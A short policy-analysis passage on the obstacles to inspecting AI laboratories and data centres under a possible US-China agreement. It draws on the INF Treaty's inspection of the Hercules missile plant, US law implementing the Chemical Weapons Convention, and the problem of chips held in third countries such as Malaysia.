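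Private companies can be inspected. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of an American missile plant owned by a private company, Hercules. But Hercules was a defence contractor that made missile parts for the government, whereas an AI company has commercial customers, investors and competitors. An AI company might fear that a foreign inspector would reveal its methods to a rival. However, it might support inspections if they ensured that its competitors obeyed the same limits, much as American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention.

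Domestic law can weaken an international right to inspect. The US law passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to have a warrant if an owner refuses them entry. It also allows the president to block an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows no refusal. Congress would probably demand similar protections for AI laboratories, and Beijing could then claim the same exception for its own.

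Some of the chips are outside the United States and China. To inspect an American company's data centre in Malaysia, officials might need the cooperation of the company and the American and Malaysian governments. Malaysia would have sovereign rights over the site even if it had never joined the US-China agreement.
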